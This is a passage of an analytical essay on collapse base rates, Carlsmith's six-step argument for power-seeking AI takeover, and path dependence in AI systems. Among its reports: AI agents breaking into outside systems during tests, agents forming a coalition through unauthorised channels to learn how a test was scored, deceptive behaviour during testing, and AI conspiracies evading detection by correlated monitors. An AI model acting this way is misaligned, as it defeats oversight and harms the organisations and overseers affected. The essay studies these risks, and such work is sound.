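The base rate of collapse, or how often it has happened in comparable cases, depends on what counts as a collapse. Burja counts roughly twelve dark ages in Eurasia, or about one every four centuries since the first states. Kemp's databases contain hundreds of fallen regimes, and counting each one would make collapse an ordinary event in any century. But a regime can fall without its society losing many people or skills, so the larger number is no guide to how often societies suffer those losses.

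Even a well-known case like the Maya decline can be hard to classify. UBC's *What is societal collapse and why does it matter?* gives two possible explanations for the fall in population. People may have died of hunger, disease and war, or they may have moved in search of better opportunities. Only the first would suggest a societal collapse. An essay in Aeon describes a gradual decline over three centuries, which is slow for a collapse.

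The evidence is also uneven. Burja notes that elites wrote almost all of the surviving accounts, so historians know most about what elites lost. Greek farmers may have welcomed the fall of a palace they had to supply with wool. Evidence about recovery tends to be too encouraging, because Jehn's averages cover only regions that did develop complex societies. Humanity's long survival is also weaker evidence of safety than it looks, since nobody would be here to observe it if humans had died out.

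No societal collapse has yet been global. A rule devised by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace turns a clean record like this into a probability. If something has not happened in n periods, and one starts with no idea how likely it is, its probability in the next period is

1/(n + 2)

Counting the fifty centuries or so since the first states gives 1/52, or about 2 per cent, for the coming century. But for most of that time a global collapse was impossible because there was no global economy. Counting only the five centuries since regular voyages linked the Americas to Europe, Africa and Asia gives 1/7, or about 14 per cent, and counting only two industrial centuries gives 25 per cent. These are not serious forecasts, and they include collapses that would later reverse. The result depends more on which centuries are counted as comparable than on anything that happened in them.

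Several writers think a single connected economy differs in kind from regional states. Tainter wrote that no nation can now collapse alone, so the next collapse will be global. Manheim argues that a certain type of complexity makes societies fragile, perhaps inevitably. The Aeon essay cites the 1977 blackout in New York, when looting broke out and police made 4,500 arrests, whereas a power failure in 1877 would hardly have affected the city. The essay also expresses doubt that people could rebuild after a deep collapse, because groups and institutions now hold knowledge that individuals lack.

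Rodriguez is less worried about how connected critical systems are. Most of the experts she consulted thought these systems would be exceedingly unlikely to fail everywhere if half the world's people died but the infrastructure survived. A few, including Dartnell, disagreed. Her view seems more plausible for a pandemic, which leaves infrastructure intact, than for a war that destroys power stations on several continents.

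The Bronze Age Mediterranean may be the closest precedent, though it is only one case. Its states relied on one another for trade and several fell within a few decades, but writing survived in places that escaped the worst of the collapse. Egypt kept its scribes despite losing territory, and the Greeks eventually learned to write again from the Phoenicians.

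## The argument that AI systems take control

Historians can study hundreds of regional collapses, but nobody has seen an AI takeover, so people who expect one have to argue from how developers build AI systems and what such systems would have reason to do. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith split this argument into six steps and put a probability on each in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He wrote the report for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded research on AI risk among other causes.

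### Six steps and three sets of numbers

The argument is about AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy, engineering or persuasion. They make plans and carry them out. They also understand the world well enough to see what they could gain from power over people. Carlsmith calls these APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware.

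Two other sets of estimates show where people disagree with him. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned about superintelligence for many years, gave his in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. The company Good Judgment also asked superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting events, to review the report. Carlsmith published their combined answers from May 2023 in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have come true:

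| By 2070 | Carlsmith | Soares | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can build APS systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 85% | 80% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 100% | 90% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 90% | 58% |
| Some systems in use seek power and together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 95% | 25% |
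| This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 100% | 40% |
| **All six multiplied** | **5%** | **69%** | **0.2%** |

Carlsmith's result comes from

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

He called his 2021 estimate of 5 per cent unstable. When he tried low and high values for the six steps, the result ranged from about 1 to 40 per cent. By May 2022 he had raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent. In November 2025 he wrote in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that AI had a "double-digit" probability of destroying humanity's future. That claim is broader because it is not tied to the six steps or to 2070.

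The superforecasters gave the first three steps a higher combined probability than Carlsmith did, 42 per cent against his 21 per cent. But they put the chance of catastrophe if those steps occurred at only 0.5 per cent, while he put it at about 25 per cent. They disagree mostly about what happens once people can build dangerous systems.

### Whether people will build such systems

The first step has gained the most support since 2021. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, measures the length of task that a model can complete half the time, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. That length was about three and a half minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and over three and a half hours for GPT-5 in 2025. In May 2026 METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) reported that the length had doubled every 89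 days since 2024, a rate that would multiply it about seventeenfold in a year.

METR later corrected its method, which cut recent values by up to a fifth, and it warns that its current tasks cannot reliably measure values above 16 hours. The measure also requires a model to succeed only half the time. Most of the tasks involve software, so they do not test whether a system understands what it could gain from power over people. Even so, systems that can carry out long plans look much more likely to be built by 2070 than they did when Carlsmith wrote.

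*Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) disputes the premise behind fears of an AI takeover. El Louadi, who also co-wrote the reply to Acemoglu's model of knowledge collapse, traces these fears to the mathematician I. J. Good. In 1965 Good suggested that a machine cleverer than its makers could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and so on in an "intelligence explosion". El Louadi finds no example of this in the sixty years since, and writes that human researchers came up with every major advance between 2023 and 2025. He also reports that annual research spending rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion while the annual gain on MMLU, a widely used exam for language models, fell from 16.1 points to 3.6.

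The exam is weak evidence of a slowdown because the best models were already near the maximum score. The absence of an intelligence explosion is a better objection, though it matters less to Carlsmith's argument, which allows for gradual progress. It has also weakened since El Louadi wrote. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervised the work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate it. That is far from a runaway process, but AI now does some of the work that El Louadi thought only humans did.

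Carlsmith's main doubt about the second step was that companies might not need systems that plan, because they might get what they wanted from a collection of narrow tools, each good at one job and none aware of the wider world. Companies have since put great effort into general-purpose agents that work through long tasks on their own, so his estimate of 80 per cent now looks cautious. Narrow tools may still do much of the economy's work, but the argument only requires that some companies also want systems that plan.

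### Why training might not fix a system's goals

Developers train a modern AI system by rewarding behaviour they like rather than by writing goals into it, and the system ends up with whatever internal tendencies produced that behaviour. Suppose a company trains an assistant to earn high ratings from customers. The assistant might learn to help customers or just to get high ratings. Both versions behave identically until the assistant finds a way to change the ratings directly.

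Testing may not reveal which version the company has, because a system that can tell a test from real use could behave well only during the test. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) lists this kind of awareness among the preconditions of the argument. Carlsmith was unsure how common such deception would be, since a system would have to care about being deployed and developers would be looking for signs of deception.

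A mistaken goal becomes dangerous if the system seeks power to achieve it, as in the paperclip story. That story relies on the idea that power helps with almost any goal, which philosophers call instrumental convergence. Carlsmith contrasts a power-seeking system with a nuclear accident, which leaves radioactive waste that is hard to clean up but does not try to prevent the cleanup.

Some researchers have tried to prove that power is useful for most goals. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad raises five challenges to these theorems, focusing on theorems by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Soares and by Alexander Turner and colleagues. Even a sound theorem about most possible goals would not show that power is useful for the goals developers choose, because they do not choose goals at random.

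Power can also be useful without being worth a fight. Let S be how much a system values a successful takeover, F how much it values a failed one, and C how much it values continuing to cooperate. If p is its chance of success, a takeover is worth attempting only if

p·S + (1 − p)·F > C, or p > (C − F)/(S − F)

With S at 100, C at 80 and F at 0, the system needs a better than 80 per cent chance of winning for an attempt to be worthwhile. If cooperation is worth only 20, any chance above 20 per cent is enough. A system that was almost sure to win would have a reason to try even if it gained little. A weaker system might be better off cooperating, especially if people treated it well and usually caught systems that rebelled.

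In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods, everyone on Earth will almost certainly die. They say that developers grow AI systems rather than design them, so nobody can choose what the systems will want. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, yet humans invented contraception. They argue that training would likewise produce a machine with strange desires, and that keeping people alive is unlikely to be the best way to satisfy them. They think the machine would almost surely win a conflict with humans, and compare it to a chess game against a far stronger player, in which a spectator can't predict the moves but can predict who will win.

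In his exchange with Soares, Carlsmith doubted that evolution is a good guide, because developers can watch for stray goals and try to prevent them, which did not happen in evolution. He also gave some weight to the possibility that AI systems will do what people train them to do. Yudkowsky expects corrections made to weak systems to stop working as the systems become more capable. One reader of the exchange could see why someone might believe this, but not why anyone would be nearly certain of it about machines nobody yet knows how to build. That seems to me a fair criticism of the certainty, but a substantial risk remains.

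El Louadi points out that today's models flatter their users, which looks more like too much deference than a pursuit of power. He adds that serious failures have become much rarer with ordinary training methods. But flattery is also a small example of the problem, because developers wanted honest, helpful answers and partly trained systems to please by rewarding answers that people liked.

The incidents of 2026 are stronger evidence that training does not reliably keep AI systems within limits. In July, according to the Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during misconfigured security tests. In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. METR's investigation suggests that the OpenAI agents that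 attacked the company Hugging Face did so mainly to learn how their test was scored.

These systems gained access that nobody meant to give them. In at least one case the access was a means to another end, which is roughly what instrumental convergence predicts. None of the reports describes a system with a lasting plan to control people. The incidents therefore make the third step more believable, but they do not show how far such behaviour would go.

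### From costly failures to permanent control

A trillion dollars of damage is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and no AI incident so far has come close. Carlsmith argued that AI might never cause that much damage because smaller failures would serve as warnings, the systems might have limited abilities or short-term goals, and companies would have strong reasons to avoid such expensive mistakes. He also expected serious failures to lead to product recalls, new laws or even international bans. People have held back from other technologies, including human cloning and, after several accidents, nuclear power.

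AI companies have begun to respond by pausing some training and testing. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. The same month, Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused some riskier kinds of training for several weeks. In late September, after further incidents, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models again.

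The pauses show that companies will give up some progress after a scare, which slightly lowers the chance that visible failures go uncorrected. But each company decided for itself when to stop and restart, and OpenAI needed a second pause within weeks of the first. Carlsmith worried that a careful company may fall behind a reckless one. Anthropic had already weakened its promise to pause for a similar reason. Semafor reported in February 2026 that the company would no longer commit to pausing if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

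The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect ordinary safeguards to work better than this. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did. Factory owners needed about forty years to get the full benefit of electric motors because they had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers. Organisations adopting AI face similar delays, along with safety rules and legal liability. They would also test an AI system on small jobs before trusting it with large ones, and a system that took orders as literally as the one in the paperclip story would fail long before anyone put it in charge of a factory.

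This is a strong objection to scenarios in which people hand over control almost overnight, but it is weaker against a system that behaves perfectly on small jobs because it is waiting for a large one. Narayanan and Kapoor treat deception as an engineering problem that developers can work on, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that developers will solve it in time. Slow adoption in the wider economy also does little to slow AI companies, which use their newest models first. Anthropic's models broke into outside organisations during tests, before any hospital or power company had to decide whether to trust them.

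A takeover would still require AI systems to overcome everyone trying to stop them. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that they might do it through numbers, without being much cleverer than people. Training a model takes far more computing power than running it, so a company that had just trained a human-level system could use the same computers to run a huge number of copies. Suppose training takes 10³⁰ calculations and each copy needs 10¹⁴ a second. A year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, so the number of copies that could run for a year is

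10³⁰ / (10¹⁴ × 3.15 × 10⁷) ≈ 300 million

The copies might also think faster than people. Carlsmith repeats Bostrom's point that computer chips can switch about two billion times a second, while neurons fire a few hundred times at most. The chips are about ten million times faster, but that does not mean the copies would think ten million times faster. Whether so many copies would work together is a separate question.

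Hundreds of millions of fast AI workers would still depend on the physical world. Carlsmith notes that new technology often requires laboratories, staff and slow experiments, and that a chip factory costs billions of dollars and is hard to hide. An AI system could steal money, hire people or persuade them, but banks, police forces and rival companies would work against it with AI of their own.

Soares thinks intelligence is the main bottleneck. Anyone with an internet connection can earn money and pay strangers to do physical work, so a sufficiently clever system could get the equipment it needed. He suggests it might design microscopic machines that spread unnoticed and then kill everyone at once. He also expects abilities to arrive in jumps, since a design 90 per cent finished does not do 90 per cent of the job. He says he could do much more with 100,000 hours of work by trained software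 engineers than with a million hours by six-year-olds.

Carlsmith found the comparison with children more convincing than the unfinished design. The first aeroplanes flew only a few hundred feet, and engineers took years to build ones that could cross an ocean. He also said it is harder to explain how a sudden takeover would happen without microscopic machines, engineered diseases or nearly unlimited hacking. Soares thinks those would easily be enough for a takeover.

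Events in 2025 and 2026 do not settle this dispute. The longer tasks that AI systems now complete, along with the break-ins, show that these systems are becoming more capable and harder to contain, but people regained control after each reported incident. Estimates of the probability of this step range from 5 to 95 per cent, and no direct evidence yet shows how a conflict with a much more capable system would end.

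### Whether losing control would be a catastrophe

Carlsmith was 95 per cent sure that permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, while the superforecasters put the probability at only 40 per cent. He regards this as largely an ethical question, and the answer depends partly on whether AI might fill the future with good lives, a possibility Greaves raised. Carlsmith is concerned that humans would have had no choice, even if sharing power with AI turned out to be right. A comparison that counts every takeover can leave out this probability, which hardly changes his 5 per cent estimate but raises the superforecasters' from 0.2 to 0.5 per cent.

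The physicist Michael Nielsen thinks the debate focuses too much on AI that escapes control. In a talk on why experts disagree, he argues that the main danger is the power superintelligence would give people. A doomsday cult such as Aum Shinrikyo, which released nerve gas in Japan in the 1990s, might use an obedient system to develop a far deadlier weapon. Safeguards on one company's model would not help much if others built models without them. Nielsen also warns that research on making AI obedient can speed up progress towards such abilities.

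If he is right, the six steps leave out much of the danger from AI. But if a cult destroyed civilisation using an AI that followed its orders, the AI would not have taken control, so the result would count as collapse or extinction rather than takeover. It would not count as collapse through fragmented knowledge either. Solving the problem of AI goals could therefore make takeover much less likely without much reducing the risk of other catastrophes.

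### Whether multiplying the steps misleads

Soares objects to the method as well as the numbers. People who want to sound reasonable avoid extreme probabilities, so each extra step they multiply in lowers the result. Someone who gives each step a 50 per cent chance gets 12.5 per cent with three steps and 1.6 per cent with six. The same method can make survival look unlikely. In Soares's example, humanity survives if it has at least twenty years to prepare, the technical problem is fairly easy and the research community is competent. If these conditions have chances of 50, 75 and 60 per cent, the chance of survival is 22.5 per cent.

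Carlsmith replied that people might survive without all three, for instance if they had less time but the problem was easy. He also thinks some claims have many parts whose probabilities should be multiplied, such as the prediction that a man will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats him. Carlsmith had tried a three-step version of his own argument, with probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 per cent, and again got about 5 per cent. This is only a modest check, since he admitted he was already used to thinking in six steps.

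Multiplying probabilities can also give the wrong answer when the steps share a cause. Suppose the world is equally likely to be careless or careful with AI, and each of five steps has a 90 per cent chance of happening in a careless world and a 30 per cent chance in a careful one. Each step's average chance is 60 per cent, and multiplying the five averages gives about 8 per cent. But the correct chance that all five steps happen is the average of 0.9⁵ and 0.3⁵, which is about 30 per cent. Each step that happens is evidence that the world is careless, which makes the next step more likely. Carlsmith's method allows for this by asking for each probability on the assumption that the earlier steps have happened, but people may not adjust their numbers enough.

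The superforecasters may have made this mistake. Their direct estimate for the whole argument was 1 per cent, five times what their estimates for the separate steps imply. Part of the gap could come from combining many people's answers, because multiplying the median answers for each step need not give the median answer for the whole.

The six steps could also make the risk look too high. Carlsmith suspects that detailed visions of the future like this one tend to be wrong, and he notes that most of the people he discusses AI with are unusually worried about it. He also describes AI as a planner with goals in every step. If that description is misleading, several of the probabilities are too high.

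But Soares and the superforecasters all judged the same six steps, so the number of steps cannot explain why he arrived at 69 per cent and their answers multiply to 0.2 per cent. Most of that gap comes from the two steps between building a dangerous system and losing control to it.

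## Why AI systems might inherit the path dependence of human institutions

In the AI takeover Karnofsky describes, hundreds of millions of AI copies would have to work together better than the people resisting them. Human groups often work together badly because of path dependence, in which early and partly accidental choices limit which beliefs, rules or techniques people can adopt later. In the extreme case, called lock-in, a path becomes too hard to leave, even for a better one. If AI systems inherit path dependence from the people who build them, they may be worse at seizing power than we would expect from their numbers, and they may also repeat the mistakes that make societies fragile.

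### How a choice becomes hard to reverse

The rails are 4 feet 8½ inches apart on over half of the world's railway routes. Puffert's *Path Dependence* traces this gauge to horse-drawn coal tramways near Newcastle. George Stephenson knew the gauge from those tramways and kept it when he built some of the first modern railways. Most engineers have since preferred a wider one. But wheels have to fit the track, new lines benefit from joining old ones, and a company that converted alone would cut itself off from its neighbours.

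Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, modelled technologies that improve as more people adopt them. In his simplest example, some buyers prefer technology A and others prefer B. Buyers get 10 from the one they prefer or 8 from the other, plus 0.1 for every earlier buyer who made the same choice. Someone who prefers B will still choose A once

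8 + 0.1n_A > 10 + 0.1n_B, or n_A − n_B > 20

where n_A and n_B are the numbers of earlier buyers. From then on everyone buys A. If the two kinds of buyer are equally common and arrive at random, one technology wins after about 440 purchases on average, and chance decides which.

The worse technology can also win. Suppose technology A is worth 10 + 0.1n to each buyer and B is worth 4 + 0.3n, where n is the number of people who have already bought that technology. The first buyer chooses A, which makes A more attractive to the second, and nobody ever chooses B. After 90 purchases A is worth 19, but B would have been worth 31 if all 90 buyers had chosen it. Arthur (1983) found in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* that this can happen even when every individual choice is rational.

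The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis think people usually avoid such traps. For example, a company that owned B could sell it below cost at first and raise the price later. They also dispute the most famous example, the QWERTY keyboard, because studies suggest that the Dvorak layout is at most 2 to 6 per cent more efficient. Puffert replies that people often can't tell in advance which technique will be better. Lock-in also depends on how much people gain by following others. In the simulation in *Competing Technologies* (2010), lock-in often failed to occur among 10,000 buyers when that gain was halved. In the first example above, halving the gain would double the lead a technology needs and roughly quadruple the number of purchases before lock-in.

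Laws and organisations can get stuck in the same way. Lawyers train in the existing rules, businesses sign contracts that rely on them, and a court that reinterprets those rules on its own causes confusion. A strong enough authority can sometimes force a change. Jedlička notes that the United States had more than twenty incompatible railway gauges before the Civil War, and that the Union's victory helped one become the standard.

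### How sensible people copy a mistake

Beliefs can get stuck even when nobody gains by conforming. In *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) describe people who decide one after another, each seeing what earlier people chose but not the evidence they had. In an informational cascade, it becomes reasonable for people to ignore their own evidence and copy earlier choices.

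Suppose there are two options, and each person has a private clue that points to the right one 70 per cent of the time. Anyone who finds the evidence evenly balanced tosses a coin.

1. The first person follows their clue.
2. If the second person's clue agrees with the first person's choice, they choose the same. If it disagrees, they toss a coin. Both are right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 × ½, or 59.5 per cent. Both are wrong with probability 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 × ½, or 19.5 per cent. In the remaining 21 per cent of cases they choose differently.
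3. If the first two agree, the third person copies them whatever their own clue says. A contrary clue only cancels out the first person's, and the second person's choice still counts for something.
4. The fourth person learns nothing from the third, who would have copied anyway, so the fourth copies too, as does everyone after that.
5. If the first two disagree, their choices cancel out and the third person starts afresh.

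The chance that the group settles on the wrong answer is therefore

0.195 / (1 − 0.21) ≈ 0.247

or about one sequence in four. A thousand people deciding this way are right 75 per cent of the time, hardly better than one person alone. If they had pooled their clues, they would almost certainly have been right.

A cascade is much easier to reverse than a railway gauge because it rests on so little evidence. Suppose a thousand people have copied the wrong answer. One new public clue that points the other way, as reliable as any one person's, is enough to make the next person rely on their own clue again. In laboratory experiments, people also trust their own clues more often than the model predicts, which makes long cascades rarer than it implies.

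### How AI could inherit old paths

AI systems learn many human habits from the records people leave. In *Machine Culture*, Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues explain that language models mainly learn to reproduce what humans have written, including biases such as assumptions about the sex of nurses and doctors. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* compares these models to markets and bureaucracies, which also reduce what many people know to useful but incomplete summaries. A model trained on human records learns much more about the approaches people took than about those nobody tried.

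In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) looked for inherited errors by giving three companies' models 568 forecasting questions with known answers. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 1 is a perfect match. Across five subject areas, their pattern of errors also had a correlation of 0.87 with that of human forecasters before ChatGPT. Spiro concludes that the models probably absorbed human biases from their training data.

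That is plausible, but the evidence is thin. With only five subject areas, a match this close would occur by chance about one time in twenty, and newer models have replaced the ones Spiro tested. The figure of 0.77 is also less striking than it looks, because Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome. Two forecasters who answered 50 per cent to every question would have perfectly matching errors without sharing any particular bias. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues more broadly that how alike models seem depends on how one expects independent models to behave, and on which models and questions one compares.

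Models may also pass inherited beliefs back to people. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) proposes a loop in which models learn people's beliefs, repeat them to users and then learn from what those users write. The paper found sudden, lasting drops in diversity after new versions of GPT came out, which fits the hypothesis but does not show that the surviving beliefs were false. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites research that found far less variety in the concepts of models trained to suit human preferences than in those of human populations.

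Developers and governments also create path dependence. Jedlička uses the term "foundational imprints" for early technical and policy choices that leave lasting traces in later models. These include which texts to train on, which instructions a model should prioritize, and whether to release it openly or only through the company's own interface. Some Chinese models, for example, refuse to answer politically sensitive questions, in line with the country's content rules. A new model trained on their answers might keep refusing even after the rules changed. Jedlička expects regulation to keep differing between countries, so AI systems may inherit several competing sets of habits.

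Organisations also use AI under rules designed for humans. Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, gives the example of peer review at scientific journals, which worked partly because writing a paper took a lot of effort. AI can produce papers much faster than people can check them. *From Firms to Computation* (2025) warns that early uses of AI may become hard to change as technical standards, data, expertise and legal precedents build up around them.

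*The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) adapts Arthur's equation to this situation. The payoff from handing work to AI is

U = P(n)/C + r·n

where n is the number of users, P(n) is the quality of the results, C is the effort required, and r is the benefit of doing what others do. Quality may rise at first, then fall as errors spread and people lose the ability to spot them. Suppose that with 50 users the ratio P/C has fallen from 10 to 7, and r is 0.1. Each user gets 7 + 5 = 12. A more careful method with a ratio of 9 but no users pays only 9, so nobody switches alone. If all 50 switched together, each would get 14.

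Many AI products are also built on a few base models, the large general systems that companies adapt to particular tasks. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) reviews earlier work by Kleinberg and Raghavan and by Bommasani and colleagues, who found that shared scoring rules and shared components can lead separate organisations to make the same mistakes. Every employer might reject a job applicant because of a flaw in one base model, whereas independent recruiters would probably have disagreed about the applicant.

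### Hanson on digital minds

Hanson fears that human cultures are drifting towards decline, and in *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds* he asks whether AI would avoid this. He uses "digital minds" to mean human-level AI systems and computer emulations of human brains. They could replace a shrinking human workforce if they arrived before innovation stopped, and he thinks humanity will make only a little over half a century's worth of progress, at past rates, before then. But digital minds that resemble ours would get their norms from their culture, which could go wrong as ours might.

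Hanson expects competition to be much fiercer among digital minds than among people today. Their owners could create new ones faster than the economy grew, which would push wages down to subsistence. Badly adapted groups would then fail, as peasant cultures once did. The effect on cultural variety is less clear, because easy communication would make the groups more alike, while different responses to the arrival of AI might increase their differences. Hanson sees no reason to expect their norms to drift at a very different rate from ours, after adjusting for the faster pace of everything they do.

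However, Hanson expects people to control digital minds tightly, at least for a while, because they fear AI with the wrong goals. The minds could not develop their own cultures under that control, so they would drift along with humanity until they revolted. Hanson considers this a neglected downside of AI safety work. He is a little more optimistic in *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?*, where he suggests that people who don't want markets to reshape human life may let them reshape AI. This solution could fail if people loved AI systems enough to protect them from competition, or feared them enough to bind them to human culture.

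One reader asked why anyone would want AI cultures to become more adaptive when the obvious adaptation would be to cut humans out. This objection is serious because markets reward AI systems for making money, so competition might remove a habit of deferring to people as readily as a harmful one. Another reader doubted that AI cultures would face such competition, since disease and poverty should be easy to prevent in a virtual world. If Hanson is right, AI is most likely to escape our path dependence when people have the least control over how it develops.

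### What copying can and cannot preserve

Henrich's model of lost skills depends on imperfect copying, whereas copies of an AI system are exact, so a single copy is enough to preserve its skills. A company can also store a model and run it again years later, while the makers of Fogbank lost knowledge when their colleagues retired. But exact copies never improve by accident, so any progress has to come from further training.

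Training can free an AI system from human habits when fixed rules determine success, as they do in Go. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, began by studying human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned without them. Brinkmann and colleagues describe how it played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, rediscovered human strategies and found better ones. Professional players, who had hardly improved since 1950, began to play better after AlphaGo's victory. No such rules show whether a court or a hospital is well run, so an AI system learning to run one has to rely much more on human records and judgements.

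Copying a model also does not combine what the different copies have seen. Suppose 25 copies of one model each look after the water pumps in a different town and see only that town's records. The pumps keep failing because of a faulty type of valve. Each town's records independently have a 70 per cent chance of pointing to the valve and a 30 per cent chance of pointing to the pumps' operators. The copies have identical skills, but the evidence about the valve is as scattered as the knowledge in Hayek's tin shortage example.

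| What the copies share | Chance of finding the right cause |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 70% for each copy |
| Only their conclusions, one after another | 75% for the group |
| All their records | 98% for the group |

Sharing records prevents a cascade because contrary evidence remains visible and can eventually correct an early mistake. This is an advantage over human institutions, where people seldom have time to read all the evidence behind a colleague's decision. But the towns have to consent to sharing, and if rivalry, privacy law or fear of sabotage keeps their records separate, the copies inherit their owners' fragmented knowledge. The copies also can't share what nobody recorded, such as an odd noise that an experienced engineer would have noticed.

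The copies may also misread the records in the same way. If their training made them too ready to blame operators, 25 copies might all ignore the valve, and more records would not necessarily help. Even if they found the fault, the towns would still have to pay to replace equipment built around the valve. AI is therefore better placed to avoid losing know-how and to escape cascades than to avoid lock-in, because lock-in depends on what others have already built.

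### Whether AI systems would unite

Similarity could also help AI systems conspire. The researcher Lukas Finnveden argues that they will be far more alike than humans, especially inside a single company, where most may descend from a few base models. A large human conspiracy needs thousands of people, any of whom might expose it, but an AI conspiracy with as many copies might involve only a handful of independent decisions.

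Suppose each independent member has a 1 per cent chance of exposing the plot. A thousand people would keep the secret with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004 per cent. Five models, each with copies that all behave alike, would keep it with probability 0.99⁵, or about 95 per cent. Finnveden adds that AI systems that write a company's code and train its next models could pass their aims to their successors. If this happened at several companies, the AI systems could negotiate as a few factions, and humans often reach agreements in groups that small.

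Hanson doubts that AI systems would naturally side with each other against people, because they will start out inside human society, working for many different owners. Some writers compare humans to horses, which lost out to humans who coordinated better. Hanson replies that horses did not build humans or raise each one to serve a particular horse.

One of Hanson's critics responded with an imaginary island whose people hire and enslave Europeans but refuse to learn their science. After three centuries, the Europeans outnumber the islanders a hundred to one and run nearly the whole economy. The critic thinks the islanders would be foolish to feel safe just because the Europeans began as servants. The story shows that this history is weak protection, but it assumes that the Europeans would unite, which Hanson questions.

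Matthew Barnett, another researcher, doubts that even copies of the same model would automatically unite. Each copy might care about its own future or its own task, and companies adapt their models in different ways. He expects AI systems to get better at coordinating gradually, which would give people time to notice and respond. Fighting is also wasteful and risky, so AI systems might gain more by trading under a shared legal system. Barnett thinks that system would develop from today's laws, and that people could keep their property and many of their rights even after AI became much more powerful.

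On this view, path dependence protects humans because AI systems would lose out by abandoning rules that everyone already follows. That protection may not last if AI systems come to trade mostly with each other, since they would then gain less by following rules that suit humans and could agree on new ones more easily. Finnveden also points out that coups and civil wars are common in history, and he expects AI to compress more than a century of economic and technological change into a short period. Barnett accepts that a very rapid shift in power would be hard to settle peacefully.

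AI systems might not need to unite to take over. The Spanish fought a civil war among themselves while conquering Peru and still conquered it. Evidence of conflict between AI systems would therefore be only partly reassuring.

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 gives each side some support. Törnberg reports that about 700 of roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents took part, after finding an unauthorised way to communicate. They formed a coalition without being told to, as Finnveden would expect, but about 500 agents didn't join. The agents were trying to get information about how their test worked, so the episode is weak evidence about whether AI systems would unite to take control from people. Finnveden's argument is most convincing when one company relies on a single base model, while Hanson's and Barnett's doubts are more convincing when many companies run different ones.

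### When likeness helps and when it hurts

The likeness that makes joint action easier also spreads mistakes. Suppose three judges are each right 70 per cent of the time and decide by majority vote. If their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784

or about 78 per cent of the time. Three identical judges always vote the same way, so their majority is right only 70 per cent of the time, and adding more copies never improves it.

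Törnberg therefore treats agreement among agents that share a model as weak evidence. He suggests choosing reviewers from different operators and, where possible, different model families. He also suggests recording each reviewer's judgement before they see the others', which would help prevent cascades too. But he warns that rules borrowed from human institutions may not work on AI agents, since the threat of a bad reputation does little to deter an agent that its owner can copy or replace.

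AI systems planning to seize power are more likely to act together if they are alike. If a plan needs three systems and each is willing to join with probability 70 per cent, three independent systems all join with probability 0.7³, or about 34 per cent, while three identical ones all join with probability 70 per cent because they make the same choice. However, if one of the identical systems wrongly believes that nobody is watching a particular server, they all do, so none can warn the others.

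People who use AI to guard against AI face the same problem. Suppose three monitoring systems each notice 70 per cent of attempted break-ins. If their errors are independent, all three miss an attempt with probability 0.3³, or about 3 per cent. If the monitors are identical, they all miss the same 30 per cent. A company that monitors its AI with more copies of the same model therefore loses most of the benefit of having several monitors, and the copies may also share the aims of the systems they are watching.

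## What groups of AI agents do with scattered knowledge

In the example of the 25 towns with failing water pumps, the copies of an AI model found the faulty valve 98 per cent of the time if they shared all their records. Researchers have since tested whether groups of AI agents pool what they know. The agents often leave out the facts that matter, even when nothing stops them from sharing.

### Facts that only one agent has

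The usual test is the hidden-profile task from social psychology. Every member of a group knows the same facts, which favour a wrong answer. Each member also has a private fact, and the group can find the right answer only by combining the private facts.

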